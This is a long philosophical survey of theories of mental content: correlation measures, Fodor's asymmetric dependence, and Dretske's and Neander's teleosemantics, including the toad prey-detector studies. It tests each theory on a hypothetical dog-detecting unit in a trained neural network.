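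Usher's second condition creates another difficulty for R. The network's "dog" output combines R with a unit for fur, so it is probably better evidence of a dog than R is. If the output counts as a rival detector, R does not represent dogs. Artiga and Sebastián raise this objection in a general form. Vision and hearing can both track a moving object, and scientists have proposed that this duplication helps infants follow the object when it passes out of sight. On Usher's conditions, if either the visual or the auditory brain state is even slightly better evidence of the object's path, the other cannot represent it.

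Artiga and Sebastián also discuss mimicry. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. If a predator's "bee" state fires at 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and droneflies are more common, most of its firings are false. They object that content then depends on population numbers in the wrong way, since killing some bees could change what the predator's state represents. This is a good objection to determining content by each cause's share of the firings, but Usher's first condition avoids it, because killing bees does not change how reliably each remaining bee sets off the state.

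Their other version of the case is harder for Usher to answer. Where mimics are common, looking like a bee protects bees less, so bees might evolve to look less typical. Droneflies would then set off the predator's state more reliably than bees, and by Usher's first condition the state would represent droneflies. But droneflies are harmless, and the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state represents something dangerous. Rupert discusses a similar case, in which a female's mate-recognition state responds more reliably to males of another species than to males of her own, and at one point he seems willing to accept that it represents those other males.

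### Roche and Sober's hard problem

These difficulties all concern particular measures, and a better measure might avoid them, but Roche and Sober give a more general reason for doubt. They consider theories that determine content using only a list of possible causes and the probabilities connecting those causes with a detector's firing. To pass their disjunction test, a theory must be able to give the content as "dog", rather than "fox" or "dog or fox", when both animals sometimes accompany the firing. To pass their distality test, it must be able to give the content as "dog", rather than an earlier cause or the image on the retina, when the dog is one link in a chain of causes. Such chains can be long. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) includes the light that enters the eye and even the dog's ancestors among the causes of a "dog" state.

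A theory passes each test if it gives the right answer for even one set of probabilities, however unrealistic, so failing counts against a theory much more than passing counts in its favor. Roche and Sober call the challenge of passing both tests the hard problem. Their argument, using the dog detector as an example, runs as follows.

1. Suppose the content is the cause with the largest share of firings. If foxes ever accompany the firing, "dog or fox" has a larger share than "dog". The theory fails the disjunction test.
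2. Suppose instead that the content is the cause with the highest hit rate. "Dog" can have a higher hit rate than "dog or fox", so the theory passes the disjunction test.
3. But a dog affects the detector only by way of the image, and it does not always produce the image. The hit rate for dogs is therefore an average:
   P(fires | dog) = P(image | dog) × P(fires | image) + P(no image | dog) × P(fires | no image).
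4. The detector fires more often with the image than without it, so this average is lower than P(fires | image). The image has a higher hit rate than the dog, and the theory fails the distality test.
5. Other simple theories also fail at least one test. Some require a probability of 1, some require only that the cause make the firing more likely, and some choose the cause that raises the probability most.
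6. Joining two or more of these theories with "and" or "or" produces 240 hybrids. Each of them also fails at least one test.

Choosing the cause that accounts for the largest share of firings does pass the distality test. In Roche and Sober's example, the intermediate cause never occurs without the object, but the object sometimes occurs without the intermediate cause, and the detector occasionally fires when it does. The object accounts for about 68% of the firings and the intermediate cause for about 63%. So some theories can exclude the fox and another can exclude the image, but none of the original theories or the hybrids can do both.

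For R, even the share of firings gives the wrong answer. R's activation follows from the pixels by fixed arithmetic, so a given pattern of pixels either always makes R fire or never does. The condition that the photograph has one of the patterns that make R fire therefore holds exactly when R fires. Its hit rate and share of firings are both 1.00, and its mutual information is about 0.569 bits, the most possible for a detector that fires as often as R does. This condition scores higher than "dog" and all the combinations in the table on every measure.

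A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that the object might still be the best-correlated cause, because it produces different retinal images on different occasions, and each image accounts for only a few firings. Roche and Sober replied that the disjunction of all those images may account for at least as many firings as the object does. The set of pixel patterns that make R fire is such a disjunction.

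### Replies for the correlation theorist

The argument depends on which candidates are on the list, so one reply is to shorten the list. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds removes "dog or fox" and probably the pixel patterns too. Of the four kinds of input in R's table, only dogs and foxes are natural kinds in any ordinary sense. R fires on 90% of dogs but only 30% of foxes, so its content is "dog", and firing on a fox is an error, as it seems to be.

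But the response to car fronts also becomes an error, even though the network uses it to recognise cars. Rupert allows a term to apply to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above all others. This exception would not cover R, because 60% is not roughly equal to 90% and car fronts are not a natural kind. It might also fail for some mimics, because, as Artiga and Sebastián note, it cannot distinguish a state that represents both bees and droneflies from one that represents only bees and is mistaken roughly half the time.

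They also doubt that the restriction solves the distality problem. Rupert counts as natural any kind that a successful science finds useful, provided that the science does not itself deal with thoughts and meanings. Light and certain patterns of brain activity seem to qualify, which makes them candidates for the content again. A stricter definition would exclude them, but it would also imply that no state can represent them, and some states plausibly do.

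Eliasmith restricts the list differently. He noticed that a neuron's activity probably depends most on the activity of other neurons, so he excludes everything inside the system that does the computing. For R, this removes the other units in the network, and perhaps the pixels, if they count as part of the computation. It doesn't remove the light that reached the camera, which is outside the network but also comes between the dog and R. Artiga and Sebastián add that the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

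Another reply is to look for a better measure. Roche and Sober show that neither the standard correlation coefficient nor a theory based on average mutual information passes the distality test. They did find one measure that passes both tests:

P(cause | fires)² − P(cause)².

They don't recommend this measure, since nothing explains why the probabilities should be squared rather than, for example, cubed. It also fails a slightly harder disjunction test, in which both causes make the firing more likely. R is such a case, because it fires on 30% of foxes but only about 13% of all photographs. All three causes together score 0.85 on this measure, while "dog" scores 0.44. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes a different theory based on information and claims that it solves the misrepresentation and disjunction problems, but a purely statistical theory also needs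 an answer to the distality problem.

Roche and Sober do not think their result shows that every purely statistical theory must fail. They compare the search for one to the research programme in biology that explains traits by natural selection, which nobody should abandon merely because it has not yet solved one problem. Artiga and Sebastián are more pessimistic and suggest adding a notion of function, so that a state could have the function of representing a distant object even though it correlates better with something nearer. They recognise that this would be a large concession. If states usually correlate best with nearby causes but represent distant ones, it is unclear what correlation contributes to their content.

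## Fodor's answer: asymmetric dependence between causal laws

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor based a theory of content on why foxes set off a dog detector, whereas correlations record only how often they do. Foxes set it off only because they look like dogs and dogs set it off. If dogs did not set it off, foxes would not either. But if foxes stopped setting it off, perhaps because the perceiver learned to tell the two animals apart, dogs would still do so. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a detector represents the cause on which all its other causes depend.

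### The conditions

Fodor gave his fullest statement of the theory in the essay "A Theory of Content" (1990). He was writing about symbols in a "language of thought", the language-like code in which he believed people think. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, lists the conditions, which run as follows for a detector *D* that represents dogs:

1. It is a law that dogs cause *D* to fire.
2. Dogs have actually caused some of *D*'s firings.
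3. If anything else actually causes *D* to fire, its doing so depends asymmetrically on dogs' doing so.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, calls the theory a moving target. The 1987 version contained only the law and the asymmetric dependence. Fodor added the condition about actual causes in 1990 and dropped it in 1994. Without that condition, a state could mean "water" only if the thinker could distinguish water from everything else that would cause the state, including substances the thinker will never meet.

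That condition also created a problem for thoughts about things that do not exist. No unicorn has ever caused a thought, so no simple state could mean "unicorn". Baker argued that dropping the condition does not solve the problem, using an example that Uslu (2024) recounts in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*. She imagined "shunicorns", small zebras with a horn in the middle of the forehead, which would cause "unicorn" thoughts just as unicorns would. Since neither animal exists, there is no reason to treat one connection as more basic than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible solution for causal theories in general: treat the thought of a unicorn as a compound of thoughts about horses and horns, and apply the theory only to the parts.

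Unlike the laws of physics, each law in these conditions concerns a single state in a single individual, and learning, ageing or injury can create or abolish it. It also holds only when other things are equal, so an unnoticed dog in a dark room does not refute it. Systematic mistakes, such as taking foxes at dusk for dogs, also follow laws, so the theory has to explain why those laws do not affect the state's content.

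Laws connect properties rather than individual things, which helps Fodor with descriptions of a detector's content that are too narrow. Small horses reliably make people think of horses, but Fodor held that they may do so because they are horses, not because they are small, so the law is about horses. Similarly, a dog seen from the front may make R fire because it is a dog. "Dog seen from the front" could then have a higher hit rate than "dog" without being a candidate for R's content.

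### When one law depends on another

As Greenberg explains it, one law depends on another if the other law's holding is part of what makes it hold. The usual test is a pair of conditionals:

- If dogs did not cause *D* to fire, foxes would not either.
- If foxes did not cause *D* to fire, dogs still would.

The fox law depends asymmetrically on the dog law if both conditionals are true. Fodor often used this test, but by 1990 he no longer regarded it as a definition. He thought relations between laws are more basic than such conditionals and make them true.

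Philosophers often evaluate conditionals like these by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The less a world differs from the actual one, the nearer it is. On Fodor's earlier reading, there is a nearby world in which dogs set off *D* but foxes do not, and it is nearer than any world in which foxes set off *D* but dogs do not. In 1991 he restated this as the claim that, other things being equal, it takes more change to remove the dog law and keep the fox law than to remove the fox law and keep the dog law.

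Fodor made this revision in reply to Paul Boghossian. In *Naturalizing Content* (1991), Boghossian argued against every theory that explains meaning by information. According to Cohen, Boghossian held that asymmetric dependence turns into an appeal to ideal conditions. A world in which only dogs set off *D* is a world with ideal conditions for recognising dogs. Fodor had himself rejected theories that rely on normal or ideal conditions, but he thought he did not have to describe the conditions, because people can know that a law holds without knowing everything that would happen in ideal circumstances. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws, for example, although no real gas meets the conditions those laws describe.

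The dependence must hold at a given time, not through history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog salivates at food and then learns to salivate at a bell. The bell acquired this effect only because food already had it, but salivation is not a thought about food. Historical dependence can also run in the wrong direction. Cohen imagines a child who learns to think of aardvarks entirely from pictures. Real aardvarks would never have triggered the child's "aardvark" state if pictures had not done so first. Fodor answers that once the child has the state, the present dependence runs the other way, and pictures trigger it only because aardvarks would.

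### Robustness and the limits of Fodor's claim

Fodor saw the many causes of a thought as a difficulty, but also as what distinguishes thoughts from natural signs. Smoke means whatever reliably produces it, so it would no longer mean fire if something else came to produce it reliably. But a thought of a dog keeps its meaning whether a dog, a fox or a question about Fido causes it. Fodor called this robustness. Some versions of his theory also require it, so that a state has content only if something besides the thing it represents can cause it.

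Fodor modeled the dependence on one found in language. *Fodor*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, illustrates it with the practice of paging someone. People can page a man by calling out "John" only because that is already his name, but they could name him John without ever paging him, so paging depends on naming but not the reverse. In language, people's intentions maintain this asymmetric dependence. Fodor suggested that the asymmetric dependence might be enough for content, whatever maintains it.

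Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient. If a state meets them, it has the content they assign, but other states may get their content in some other way. This leaves room for thoughts about addition, since addition cannot cause anything. Fodor also used the fact that he claimed only sufficiency to answer critics who described real states that fail the conditions. He replied that he needed only imaginary cases that meet them, and that in such cases "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals".

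Greenberg gives two reasons why this defence is too easy. First, a sufficient condition applies to any real state that meets it. If a person's "dog" state met the conditions for meaning "furry thing", the theory would assign it the wrong content, so Fodor has to show that this does not happen. Second, the same defence would let anyone solve the disjunction problem by picking any property, *Z*, and stipulating a case in which the right causal connections have *Z* and the wrong ones lack it. A solution has to identify something that separates the right responses of real detectors from the wrong ones.

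### Stimulating the brain directly

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued that electrodes, drugs and tumours are a problem for this theory too. If electrodes can produce a person's "cow" state directly, their ability to do so does not seem to depend on cows' ability to produce it. If almost any brain state could arise in this way, almost no state would have one cause on which all its other causes depend, as the theory requires.

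One possible reply is that the 1990 conditions mention only things that *actually* cause the state, and most people never have electrodes in their brains. But then one session with an electrode would deprive a patient's state of its content, even if the patient still recognised cows exactly as before. A defender could instead say that the electrode's power to cause the state does depend on the power of cows to cause it. Uslu, who thinks Fodor's theory may overcome its problems, says there seems to be no concrete evidence for this dependence. Excluding electrodes because they bypass perception and thought would be more natural, but the conditions do not contain that restriction.

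### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time people could not distinguish them and called both jade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Fodor's conditions to a state that both minerals cause. Because the two seem identical, if either mineral did not cause the state, the other would not either. Each law depends on the other, so the state cannot mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". Nor can it mean "jade", because breaking the law for either mineral would also break the law for jade. The theory therefore gives the state no content, even though people did think about jade.

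Fodor discussed a similar case, the imaginary liquid XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. His reply, which Greenberg quotes, is that people intend to use "water" only for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. If they could tell the two liquids apart, they would keep applying the word to water and stop applying it to XYZ, so the XYZ law depends on the water law. This reply works for water because all the local samples are water, but it fails for jade if the samples included both minerals. It also doesn't apply to a detector that has no intentions.

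Wherever there is an aardvark, there is also an undetached part of an aardvark, such as its leg or front half, and no possible world contains one without the other. Cohen therefore argues that neither the law connecting aardvarks to a thought nor the law connecting undetached aardvark parts to it can depend asymmetrically on the other. In 1994 Fodor proposed using the inferences a person draws with the thought to choose between such contents, which adds something to the theory besides causal laws.

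### The patterns between the dog and the detector

The retinal image that comes between a dog and a detector can also make the theory give the wrong answer. To show this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first supposes that every dog casts the same pattern of light on the retina.

1. It is a law that the pattern causes the detector to fire.
2. If the pattern stopped causing it to fire, dogs would stop too, because they have no other route to it.
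3. But dogs could stop causing it to fire because their appearance had changed. The old pattern, if something else cast it, would still work.
4. The dog law therefore depends asymmetrically on the pattern law, and the detector represents the pattern.

Fodor replied that real dogs cast countless patterns and also affect people through sounds and smells. No particular pattern is essential, since if one stopped working, the others would still connect dogs with the state. The list of patterns is also open-ended, because a person who learns more about dogs can recognise them by new signs. Fodor did not think a state could represent an open-ended list.

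This makes it harder to argue that the state represents a pattern, but it does not show that the state represents dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dogs could stop causing the state if their look and sound changed, while all the old patterns still caused it. The pattern laws do not depend on the dog law, and the dog law does not depend on any single pattern law. Since no law is basic to all the others, the state has no content under Fodor's conditions.

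### Robustness without asymmetry

In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) tried to show that Fodor's conditions either are not sufficient for content or refer to meaning without explaining it. Cohen reports that they offered a counterexample and concluded that asymmetric dependence cannot explain robustness in general. As their title suggests, a state may keep its meaning across many different causes even if those causes do not depend on one another as Fodor described.

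Cummins had already identified a reason to expect this. In *Covariance II* he divides the route from an animal to the mental state into two links. The animal has a certain look, and the look causes the state. With dogs and foxes in place of his mice and shrews, there are three ways to break the route:

| What changes | Do dogs still cause the state? | Do foxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes stop looking like dogs | Yes | No |
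| Dogs stop looking the way they do now | No | Yes |
| The doglike look stops causing the state | No | No |

To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to remove the fox's effect by changing how foxes look, and remove the dog's effect by breaking the link from how dogs look to the state. Using the first method for both animals would make neither law depend on the other, while using the second for both would make each law depend on the other. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using a different rule for each animal, but he doubts that such a complicated pair of conditionals could explain *why* a state means "dog".

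Greenberg reaches a similar result without comparing possible worlds. Laws of this kind hold because of mechanisms, so he asks which parts of their mechanisms the laws share. His example is a person who regularly mistakes slow comets for stars. The mechanism of the star law includes the person's eyes, beliefs and intentions, and also the light that stars give off. For the comet law to depend asymmetrically on the star law, its mechanism would have to include the whole mechanism of the star law. It does not, because the comet law does not need starlight. Slow comets would still have their effect on the person even if thick dust surrounded every star and stopped stars from having theirs.

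Fodor assumed that removing the star law would require changing what the person means by "star", which would remove the comet law as well. Greenberg answers that this ignores the part of the mechanism outside the person. A defender might say that the dust merely interferes with the star law, as darkness interferes with seeing a dog. But not every change can count as interference, or else laws would hold even where their mechanisms did not exist. Greenberg admits that he cannot say exactly how interference differs from a missing mechanism, and argues only that there must be a difference.

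The objection is stronger for thoughts caused by other thoughts. A person may think of stars whenever someone mentions Van Gogh, because he painted a famous night sky. No change to the stars would immediately break this association. It can even survive a change in the person that removes the star law, such as losing the eyesight needed to see stars. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* presents the argument from mechanisms as more fundamental than the many counterexamples to Fodor's theory, because the argument applies to mental symbols in general.

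### Whether meaning explains the dependence

William Seager, Charles Wallis, Martha Gibson, and Adams and Aizawa all objected that Fodor reversed the order of explanation. A "dog" state is a chemical and electrical event in the brain, and it is hard to see why foxes could produce that event *only because* dogs can. The obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and the person mistakes foxes for dogs. But if the meaning explains the dependence, the dependence cannot also create the meaning.

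Fodor could not accept that answer. According to *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook, 1997), by the time of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he took content to consist in a relation between the brain and the world. He replied that the theory does not have to describe the mechanism that maintains this relation. The mechanism may well involve beliefs and intentions, but a state has its content because the pattern of laws exists, however that pattern arises.

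Cummins thinks that this technically meets Fodor's requirement but explains nothing. He compares it to the old theory that temperature depends on a substance called caloric. We could identify caloric, without mentioning temperature, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, but that would not explain what caloric is. Cohen finds a similar circularity in the phrase "other things being equal". Looking through a microscope prevents a person from recognising an aardvark but is necessary for recognising a paramecium, so which conditions count as equal seems to depend on what the state represents.

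Greenberg thinks the theory is appealing partly because people confuse Fodor's claim, that foxes cause a person's "dog" state only because *dogs* cause it, with the undisputed claim that foxes cause it only because the state means "dog". Fodor's claim is much less obvious. The critics' objection is strongest for human thoughts, where meanings and intentions could explain the dependence instead. In an artificial network, training could make two responses rely on the same weights without anyone having to say what the unit means, so the dependence would at least have a cause that does not presuppose content.

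### Changing R's weights

Neither Fodor nor the critics above tested the theory on a trained network. What follows applies Greenberg's question about shared mechanisms to R, with invented numbers. Suppose that R receives signals from three earlier units, which respond to snouts, fur and car grilles, and that

R's activation = 2 × snout + 1 × fur + 3 × grille.

R fires when its activation is above 2. A typical dog produces a snout signal of 1.0 and a fur signal of 0.8. A fox that makes R fire produces signals of 0.8 and 0.7. A car front produces a grille signal of 1.0 and nothing else. Changing the weights then has these effects:

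| Change | Dog | Fox | Car front |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80, fires | 2.30, fires | 3.00, fires |
| Snout and fur weights set to 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent | 3.00, fires |
| Snout weight cut from 2 to 1.6 | 2.40, fires | 1.98, silent | 3.00, fires |
| Grille weight set to 0 | 2.80, fires | 2.30, fires | 0, silent |

The detector responds to foxes and dogs through the same connections, so removing those connections removes both responses. A smaller adjustment, of the kind that further training might produce, removes only the fox response. Removing only the dog response takes a much larger change, with the snout weight falling below about −3.3 and the fur weight rising above about 6.7. By Fodor's 1991 comparison of changes, the fox response depends asymmetrically on the dog response, so firing on a fox is an error. The detector responds to car fronts through a separate connection, so either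 that response or the dog response can be removed without the other.

The result for foxes depends on which changes are available. Suppose the network also has a unit for floppy ears, not yet connected to R. If training added a connection with a weight of −0.9, R would stop firing at floppy-eared dogs that gave an ear signal of 1.0 but would still fire at foxes. A connection from a unit for upright ears could remove the fox response with a weight of only −0.4. The fox response is easier to remove only because the fox's activation is closer to the threshold. In this version of the test, asymmetric dependence reflects how strongly each animal activates R. If foxes activated R more strongly than dogs, the test would classify the response to dogs as the error, which is the same difficulty that mimics create for theories based on the hit rate.

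The weights are also only part of the mechanism. Suppose they stayed the same but dogs came to have flat faces and no fur. R would no longer fire at dogs, but it would still fire at foxes. By Greenberg's test, therefore, the fox response does not depend on the dog response. Both depend on the effect of the snout-and-fur pattern on R. If the pattern stopped making R fire, dogs and foxes would stop too, but the pattern would still make R fire if dogs looked different. The pattern is therefore a better candidate than "dog" for R's content.

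Fodor's reply about open-ended lists is weaker for R than for people. A person can learn new signs of a dog at any time, but the weights stay fixed after training ends. The set of pixel patterns that make R fire is then enormous but finite. R also gets all its information about snouts through a single unit, and this arrangement is closer to the simple case of one pattern than anything in human vision is.

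An engineer who sets R's activation by hand also creates a cause that does not depend on dogs. Under the 1990 conditions, the first time anyone did this, R would lose whatever content it had. That would be strange, because the weights would not have changed.

### Dogs, car fronts and disjunctive laws

Even if a defender sets aside the patterns and the engineer, the car fronts are still a problem for Fodor's answer. Uslu reports a related objection by Aytekin and Sayan. Horses can cause "cow" thoughts because they look like cows, but milk causes them without resembling a cow. They argue that Fodor was wrong to treat these two kinds of cause alike, because without a shared property, breaking the connection between cows and "cow" thoughts need not break the connection between milk and those thoughts. Car fronts have no more in common with dogs than milk has with cows, and in R's case we can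 see directly from the separate weights that the connections are independent.

R might represent "dog or car front", since neither its connection to dogs nor its connection to car fronts is more basic than the other. According to Cummins, Fodor holds that a concept is truly disjunctive, representing either of two things, when its connections to them are on a par. But this content meets Fodor's conditions only if it is a law that dogs-or-car-fronts cause R to fire. Fodor could not exclude such a law just because the category is unscientific. Greenberg points out that Fodor had accepted laws about shirts and crumpled things, since people can think about both.

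The conditions do not specify when a law about "A or B" stops holding, and R's content depends on the answer. The table shows what R would represent under each possible answer, considering only one pair of causes at a time. It assumes, as the weight changes suggested, that the law connecting foxes to R depends on the law connecting dogs to R, but that the law connecting car fronts to R does not.

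| When a law about "A or B" holds | Content for dogs and foxes | Content for dogs and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Only if A and B both make R fire | "dog" | none |
| If at least one of them makes R fire | none | "dog or car front" |
| Never, because disjunctions cannot figure in laws | "dog" | none |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the reading in the top row to argue that the theory excludes foxes. It treats the law about "dogs or foxes" as broken when foxes stop causing the state, even though dogs still cause it. On the same reading, the law about "dogs or car fronts" breaks when car fronts stop making R fire. Dogs still make R fire after that change, so the dog response does not depend on the disjunctive law, and R has no content.

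If one working cause is enough, the car fronts are no longer a problem, but the foxes are. The law about "dogs or foxes" then breaks only when dogs stop making R fire, which also breaks the law about dogs. Each law depends on the other, so the theory cannot distinguish between "dog" and "dog or fox". For the same reason, when all three causes are included, it cannot distinguish between "dog or car front" and "dog or fox or car front".

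A defender could avoid the conflict by adding a rule based on Cummins's description. Under this rule, we compare the laws for single kinds of thing, discard every law that depends asymmetrically on another, and only then join the remaining kinds with "or". R then represents "dog or car front", so responding to the fox is an error and responding to the car front is not, as the network's use of R suggests. However, the rule goes beyond Fodor's three conditions, and it works only if the list of kinds excludes patterns. If the list includes them, we discard the dog law too, and R represents "snout-and-fur pattern or grille pattern".

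## Content as what the detector was selected to respond to

In 1984 Fodor thought that only a natural function could separate the causes a detector represents from its other causes. Teleosemantic theories develop this idea by making a detector's content depend on what some part of the system is for, which usually depends on that part's history. Fred Dretske and Karen Neander looked for the function in the mechanism that produces the signal. On their versions, a dog detector represents dogs because selection or learning favoured it for responding to dogs, whatever else sets it off now.

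### Functions that can fail

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts today because pumping helped earlier animals survive, while the noise contributed nothing. A function in this sense is a selected effect, something that earlier items of the same kind did that caused selection to favour them. Functions can lapse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but flying is no longer a function of a penguin's flippers.

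An item can have a function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete the hormone melatonin, but that is still its function because earlier glands did so. Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a failure of this kind. If a detector has the function of responding to dogs, a fox can set it off without becoming part of what it represents.

Cummins instead defined a part's function as its contribution to some activity of the whole system. This definition does not depend on the part's history, but defenders of the selected-effects account object that it cannot explain malfunction, since a part that stopped contributing would lose its function rather than fail to perform it.

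### Dretske's bacterium and the role of learning

Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" combined function with his earlier concept of information. In his terms, a state *indicates* a condition if it carries information about it. Nothing can indicate falsely, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske considered a simple example from nature, ocean bacteria that live away from oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, respond to the earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them upwards to their death.

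Dretske saw that whether this is misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnetosomes' function. They have failed if their function is to indicate conditions without oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked and the bacterium was unlucky. Selection favoured them because they indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the field's direction, so it does not settle which description is right. A second sense, such as one for light, would not help, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

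Dretske proposed that a creature can represent something determinately only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. There is then no fixed list of signals that its state could represent instead. But on this view, innate perceptual states could never be false. R would probably not qualify either, because it cannot learn new signs of a dog after training.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still held that the contents that explain behaviour come from learning. Suppose that a young animal has an internal state that indicates dogs, and that running away when the state occurs keeps the animal safe. Learning strengthens the connection between the state and running. The state now causes running because of what it indicated, and indicating dogs has become its function.

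This avoids Fodor's objection to the 1981 theory. A fox that never appeared during learning cannot explain why learning strengthened a connection, so it is not part of the function. R's training did include foxes, but R's responses to them led to wrong answers, so those responses do not explain why training kept R either.

Dretske's demand for certainty is still a problem, because R's firing never made it certain that a dog was present. Training therefore cannot have favoured R for indicating dogs in his strict sense. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

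### Neander's theory

Neander developed a theory based on causation rather than certainty in papers from 1995 onwards and in the book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). In her sense, a system *responds* to something when that thing causes the system to do something. For example, a red surface may cause a visual system to enter a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly for this disposition, the system has the function of producing that state in response to red, and the state represents red. She adds a clause to address the distality problem, meant to exclude the light and images between an object and the state from what the state represents.

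Selection can only favour sensitivities that earlier systems had. If nothing in an animal's eyes or brain ever responded to whether an object was poisonous, its visual states cannot represent poison, however much poison mattered to its survival. Neander limited the theory to sensory and perceptual states, since no future event could cause a thought about tomorrow. Todd Ganson objects that even in perception, some visual cues are statistically but not causally related to an object's distance, and that the theory cannot explain how states based on these cues represent distance.

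### The toad's prey detector

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study how toads recognise prey. He put a toad in a small glass cylinder, moved pieces of card around it and counted how often it turned towards them. Toads often turned towards a bar moving lengthwise, like a crawling worm, and up to a point they turned more often if the bar was longer. They rarely turned towards the same bar when it moved at right angles to its length. They also turned towards small squares, but large ones made them crouch or retreat.

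Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* summarises the neuroscience of the toad's brain and how Neander used it. Three kinds of cell carry signals about moving objects from the eye, but their responses don't match the toad's behaviour. The match appears in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains several maps of the visual field, where cells called T5-2 respond most to the worm-like bar and make the toad turn towards it. According to *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, these cells fire before the toad turns or snaps and fall silent during the snap. Their peak rate also depends on the toad's motivation and attention, so the same bar does not always produce the same response.

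Philosophers usually discuss the frog, which catches prey in a similar way, and they disagree about whether its detector represents "small, dark, moving thing", "prey" or "food". Neander's choice for the toad is roughly "worm-like moving thing", a more exact version of the first. These contents classify the same firings differently:

| What makes the cell fire | "Worm-like moving thing" | "Prey" | "Food" |
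|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy worm | true | true | true |
| A poisonous worm | true | true | false |
| A strip of card moving lengthwise | true | false | false |
| A hand, after brain damage | false | false | false |

Neander argued that the first content best fits what the cells respond to, because a strip of card will set them off but a worm that does not look like a moving worm will not. She also rejected a suggestion from Dretske's 1988 book that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. An object is more likely to be somewhere on the toad's left than at one exact place there, so under this rule the cells would represent location less precisely than the toad's accurate aim requires.

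If a leaf blowing in the wind looks enough like a worm, then on Neander's theory the cells make no error by firing at it. Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* suggests that toads may avoid approaching such things repeatedly through habituation, a gradual loss of response to a repeated stimulus. On Neander's theory, habituation would save the toad effort without correcting a perceptual error.

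Neander's theory does allow for error. After damage to the region in front of the tectum, T5-2 cells lose their preference for worm-like shapes, and animals with such damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. On Neander's theory, these firings are false because the cells' function has not changed, whereas on the crude causal theory the cells would now represent hands and legs as well.

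Egan accepts Neander's choice among the rival contents but doubts that selection adds anything to the scientific explanation. Researchers have to find out what the cells respond to before they can say what the cells were selected for, and by then they have already explained how the toad recognises prey. Egan adds that calling the cells representations is only a convenient way to describe their responses. Her standard of correctness is the mathematical function that a system computes, so an adding machine that gives 99 for 57 plus 43 has made a mistake whatever its history.

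A list of a cell's responses does not distinguish correct firings from false ones, and Egan's mathematical standard does not make R's response to a fox an error. R adds up its weighted signals as accurately for a fox as for a dog, so if its response to the fox is a mistake, something other than the arithmetic must make it one.

### Fodor's attack on selection

By 1990 Fodor no longer thought that function could solve the problem. He imagined an environment in which every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things help a frog equally there, so its success doesn't settle which of the two its detector is for detecting. But if someone rolls a dark pellet past the frog, the detector's response is a mistake under the first description and not the second. The detector's content would then depend on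 how we chose to describe its function.

Neander replied that selection is a causal process, and that properties which always occur together can have different effects. The frog's visual cells fired because of how a fly looked, not because of its nutritional value or its place in the insect order Diptera. If flies had looked the same but contained no food, they would still have made the cells fire. The visual system was therefore never sensitive to food, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity.

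This is a good answer to Fodor's example, but Neander pointed out a harder problem. Selection often favours an item for a series of effects. She imagined antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen, which let them climb higher, reach better pasture and have more offspring. All these effects help to explain why the new haemoglobin spread. Similarly, a frog's detector responds to objects with a certain look, which helps the frog catch them, and they feed the frog. The look and the food both help to explain why the detector was selected.

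Neander held that the detector represents how the prey looks, because that is what the visual system responds to, and she argued that the science of vision needs contents of this kind. Nicholas Agar instead proposed "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that helped to cause the selection. Manolo Martínez proposed "fly", because belonging to that kind explains why the other properties occur together. In theories that start from the mechanism acting on the signal, the content is generally "food". An appeal to causes can exclude some candidates, but focusing on the visual response needs its own defence.

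### Whether training gives a unit a function

Networks did not evolve, but training, like natural selection, keeps some things because of their effects. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this meets the requirements of teleosemantics. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the correct ones, and weights that reduce it are more likely to persist. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas a training program calculates which way to change each weight, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

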